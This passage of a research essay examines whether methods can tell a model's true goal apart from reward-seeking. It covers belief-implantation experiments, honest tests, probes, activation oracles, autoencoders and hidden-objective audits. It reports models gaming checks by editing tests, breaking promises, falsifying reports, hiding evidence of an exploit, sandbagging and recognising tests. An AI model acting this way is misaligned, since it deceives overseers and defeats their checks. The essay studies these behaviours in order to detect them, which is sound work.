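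To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, except that the copy trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

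Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

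The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. A test about falsifying reports gave similar results.

The method also picked out models known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents were about coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the change.

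This is the best evidence so far that a trained model's behaviour can follow whatever it predicts will be rewarded. But the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The trend was weak or mixed in two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in other ways.

The experiments also don't identify which link in the chain the model pursues. It might pursue the grader's approval, the recorded reward or the influence over its future behaviour that reward brings. One way to test this would be to add documents explaining that the grader still scores the work but the scores no longer affect training. A model that pursues approval would keep following the grader, while one that pursues influence would have no reason to.

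Evidence from inside models is consistent with these results. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model was using its knowledge of the grader to earn reward, but possibly as a means to another goal.

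### Pursuit in some situations and reflexes in others

Learning to cheat can have effects that reward doesn't explain. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others (2025) in which training on overt cheating made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. Bad behaviour in an ungraded conversation earns no reward, so a broader change of character seems a better explanation than pursuit of reward. The change of character and the pursuit of reward can also occur separately. OpenAI looked for such a change in the versions of o3 that reasoned a lot about their graders, and found no sign of a generally malicious character.

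The blog post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that most of what users see comes from "reward-instilled reflexes", habits that were rewarded in training and continue where they no longer make sense, rather than from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes work that only looks finished, but it is very hard to get it to stop producing such work. An agent that was trying to please the user, or even a careless judge, should change its behavior when it learns what the user dislikes.

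One of the researchers behind the belief experiments replied that models clearly adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's author accepted this but maintained that the behavior depends on the situation. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not another, and they expect it to be strongest on tasks that resemble the model's training.

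The same model could therefore pursue its grader's approval in a coding test and act out of habit in a long conversation. Repeating the belief experiment on ordinary requests would show how widely the model pursues approval. If the behaviour users complain about is mainly habit, changing what the model believes about its grader should have little effect on it.

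## Can goals that agree in training be told apart before deployment?

One way to find out what goal a model pursues before deployment is to change its beliefs about its grader. More generally, designers can test the model in situations that never arose in training and where two goals would lead to different actions, or they can look inside the network. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out either method, because it shows only that training on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent.

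### Making two goals disagree

Suppose the bug-repair agent earned full reward in training, where the tests passed exactly when the bug was gone. The designers then give it a project with one faulty test, which passes only if a function returns 12 when the correct answer is 13. An agent whose goal is working code will repair the function, even though the test then fails, while an agent whose goal is passing tests will add a line that returns 12 for that input.

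Before drawing a conclusion, the designers have to rule out more ordinary explanations. The agent may not have noticed that the test is wrong, which they can check by asking it in a separate conversation what the function should return. Or it may think the user wants the tests to pass regardless, so they can state in the task that correct code matters more than a passing test. They also need several cases, because an agent choosing at random between two options has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing correctly six times in a row.

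Even a clear result doesn't distinguish between some goals. An agent that wants reward will also return 12 if it expects the tests to determine its reward. To tell it apart from an agent that only wants the tests to pass, the designers have to offer reward for something other than passing tests.

### Offering reward for an unwanted act

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how to tell such goals apart in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. In an "honest test", designers put the system in an episode where bad behaviour really will earn reward, and give it credible evidence of this. They might also let it control the whole reward process and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A trap, by contrast, deceives the system about its situation, for example by making it think it could escape.

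Say the designers offer the bug-repair agent full reward for leaving the bug in place and reporting that it is fixed.

| What the system cares about | Does it accept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Yes | Accepting earns the most reward |
| Passing tests | Only if accepting also makes the tests pass | The reward itself doesn't matter to it |
| The intended goal | No | The bug would remain |
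| Being deployed | Probably not | Accepting would give the designers a reason to remove it |

An agent that accepts the offer is probably a reward-seeker, but it could also be obedient, since designers who offer a reward for something usually want it. So the designers have to make clear that they would rather have the bug repaired. The offer also has to be real, and a real reward would normally train the agent to lie about its repairs. Designers could avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it afterward.

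A refusal is harder to interpret because the models in the last two rows of the table both refuse. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 50 are reward-seekers, 40 have the intended goal and 10 care about being deployed. A perfect honest test removes the 50 reward-seekers. The models that care about being deployed then make up 20% of those left, up from 10%.

Carlsmith thinks designers could try to tempt such models too, perhaps by giving them a secure computing cluster to use as they like. This is less reliable because nobody knows what the model wants, and it may prefer to wait for a better opportunity. A reward-seeker doesn't have to weigh whether to wait. A model with some other goal limited to the current episode is easier still to expose. If it has learned to follow its curiosity even when this is harmful, it will do so in the test despite a negative reward, because it doesn't care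 how training changes it later.

### When the system recognises the test

Both kinds of test are less informative if the system can predict what the designers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues give examples from tests where the prompt stated the grader's preference. One model's output stated that the model should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal could both have sided with the user.

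Recognition can also affect the result in the other direction. In the experiment about promises, a late version of o3 considered whether the task was a test of honesty. It decided the task wasn't one, because the grader seemed to run unit tests, and then broke its promise.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model has the intended goal if reward-seekers can recognise the test. Suppose that half of candidate models are reward-seekers. A reward-seeker fails the test 90% of the time if it doesn't recognise it and 10% of the time if it does, and a model with the intended goal fails 2% of the time. If reward-seekers never recognise the test, 9% of the models that pass are reward-seekers. If they recognise it 80% of the time, they fail 26% of the time, and 43% of the models that pass are reward-seekers. Failing is still strong evidence of reward-seeking in that case, since 93% of the models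 that fail are reward-seekers.

This should be less of a problem for an honest test, which works on a reward-seeker that fully understands the situation. But the reward-seeker has to believe the offer, which Carlsmith notes may be difficult if the designers have deceived it elsewhere.

When Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead of prompts, they found no clear sign in the results that a model doubted its implanted beliefs. They aren't sure this will last, since a more capable model might realise that someone has altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. They also had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method finds nothing in a new model, the setup may be at fault.

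### Reading what a system believes

Evidence from inside the model could help with models that recognise tests. If designers could use it to tell that the agent believes the bug is still there when it reports a successful repair, they would know the report wasn't a mistake.

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for a problem of this kind. A network learns to predict the readings of several sensors that measure whether something happened. The researchers also have trusted examples, in which the readings are known to be correct. They then take new examples where every sensor indicates success and try to find the ones where something made the readings false. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

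Another approach is to train a model to give wrong answers when the prompt contains a particular cue. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on contexts where the model answered truthfully. In the "Bob" contexts, the best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between the model's untruthful and truthful answers. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. So the models often still represented the right answer when they gave a wrong one.

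A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer any question about another model's activity. An oracle receives the activity in its prompt, along with a question in ordinary English. It learned from about a million examples with known answers: questions about hidden instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and exercises in using only the activity to predict the words before or after a passage.

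The oracles were tested on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one task, the model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, so the oracle couldn't succeed by reconstructing the text. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, the model followed coded instructions that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only prompts.

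That is real progress, but 21% is far too low to rely on, and the oracles often give wrong answers without signalling uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways but describe the capability gains as marginal. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones. When the oracle writes its answer freely, the best method they found is to ask twenty times and see how often the answers agree.

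### Explanations without labels

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description:

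activity → description → reconstructed activity

Training favours descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used the method while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had devised, and the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection.

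Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. They showed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the description alone whether the square had misled the model.

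This resembles the question about goals, because both concern what the model would have done in different circumstances. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training and then levelled off, and better versions of the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result by Karvonen and others, who tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read internal activity, including autoencoders, did no better at this than reading the transcript. The activity may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. If so, a description of the agent's thoughts as it repairs a bug may not reveal what it will do when the tests are wrong.

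### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit tests whether an investigator using several methods reaches the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward, which they had trained it to conceal. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a later exercise by other researchers, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

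Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or writing code that handles only the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had further training, in a milder or a stronger form, to stop them from disclosing the behaviour. The agent got ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

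| Investigator's tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus automatically generated text for the model to continue, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The easiest type of model to investigate had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

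Sometimes a tool found useful evidence and the investigator failed to follow it up. For the model that wrote code only for the test cases, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the code worked on other inputs. More capable investigators may make this mistake less often, since this one was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards.

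Researchers planted the behaviours in these audits with a specific round of training. Behaviours planted this way may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops over a long reinforcement learning run. The audits also don't measure how often a well-behaved model would be wrongly flagged, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour.

### Is there one goal to find?

All these methods assume that the system has a goal that a test or a probe could find. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this assumption precise without claiming that the goal is stored anywhere. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it pursues the goal predicts its decisions better than chance. For a single choice between n options, the measure is

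max over β of E[log p_β(choice)] − log(1/n)

Here p_β is the probability that an agent makes the choice if it pursues the goal with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure is 0.19 for a mouse in a maze that chooses the side with the cheese 80% of the time, 0.69 for one that always chooses that side, and 0 for one that chooses at random.

In ordinary training, an agent that repairs the bug and passes the tests 80% of the time scores 0.19 for both goals. In the case with the faulty test, an agent that passes the test instead of repairing the bug 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for both, because the basic measure gives consistent avoidance of a goal the same score as consistent pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give this second agent +0.19 for passing tests and −0.19 for repairing bugs. Even the signed version separates the goals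 only when the designers have found a case where they conflict.

They also prove a result about screening off. If the agent's choice D can affect the tests only by repairing the bug, the graph is

D → T → M → R

and the agent must look at least as directed at the repair (T) as at the test result (M), and at least as directed at the test result as at the reward (R). When the aim was to predict reward, screening off favoured the link nearest the reward. Here it favours the link nearest the agent, even if the agent only repairs bugs to get reward. The guarantee for T lapses once the agent can pass the tests some other way.

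Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now, and one could keep drawing such distinctions indefinitely. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse. If the mouse is aware only of looking for something yellow, its search for cheese depends on what is yellow in the maze.

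They also tried to read goals from networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the methods above, because those methods read a network's activity as it runs. Separately trained networks can also encode the same solution in many ways, whereas an oracle reads models closely related to the one it was trained on.

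The argument about endless distinctions is stronger, but designers can learn what they need without a complete description of the agent's goal. They need to know whether it will repair the bug or satisfy the test when it can't do both, and there is an answer even if the agent has no single goal. The answer may differ between coding and conversation, so designers would have to check each kind of work. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful within such limits. They would rather watch systems in realistic simulations, but a system that recognises a test may also recognise a simulation.

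### Does a probe have the same problem as the model?

A probe learns from labels, so the original ambiguity can return. A probe that detects "this code is correct" in the model's activity and one that detects "a careful engineer would call this correct" can both fit the same labels perfectly, as the two reporters can in the example of the diamond in the vault.

One reply is that a probe is too simple to compute an engineer's judgement by itself, so it can detect that judgement only if the model has already computed it. This is reassuring for a model that has learned little about people, but a model that reasons about its graders probably does compute it.

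The experiments with "Bob" are reassuring in a different way, because the probe's output still matched the truth when the model's answers didn't. But the researchers chose the model's errors and knew the right answers. They didn't test whether a probe's output matches the truth or the labeller's answer when the labeller is wrong. The benchmark with several sensors comes closer to testing this, because its trusted examples never include a fooled sensor.

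Oracles are trained partly to predict the next words of a text, so the correct answer is known without anyone having to judge it. Adding this task improved their answers in most of the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. It may make an oracle less likely to learn what a labeller would say, but it doesn't teach the oracle to distinguish between two goals. For that, the oracle has to generalise from other questions.

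Autoencoders use no labels after an initial stage of training on explanations written by another model. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that their training objective scores claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. If "the agent wants to fix the bug" and "the agent wants the tests to pass" let the second copy reconstruct the activity equally well, training won't favour the true one.

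Designers can also plant faults that the labellers can't see and keep them out of the probe's training data. They can then use these faults to check the probe or to choose between several probes that fit the labels. This works only for kinds of fault that the designers know how to plant.

### What result would settle the question

A convincing experiment would use models that behave identically in training, some with the intended goal and some with a different goal, such as passing tests. The auditors wouldn't know which were which. The cases would include faults that the best available evaluators miss, and the probes and oracles would be trained only on cases that those evaluators judge correctly.

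How accurate the auditors need to be depends on how common the wrong goal is and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose half of the models have the wrong goal and the audit never flags a model with the intended goal.

| Share of wrong goals that the audit finds | Chance that a model with a clean audit has the wrong goal |
|---|---|
| 22% | 44% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The first row uses the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, and the second uses the best result across all its models. Both figures are generous because the investigator had ten guesses. For a system whose mistakes could do serious harm, designers would want a result like the one in the last row. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than 1% of wrong goals, they would need about 300 independent audits without a miss. Repeated audits of the same few planted behaviours wouldn't count as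 independent, and some of the goals should be ones that developed in ordinary training, as the one in CoinRun did.

The faults that evaluators miss matter most. If the probes and oracles still matched the truth in about 99% of those cases, internal evidence could distinguish goals that feedback on behaviour can't. If they were accurate where the evaluators were right but repeated their mistakes, they would be as ambiguous as the model.
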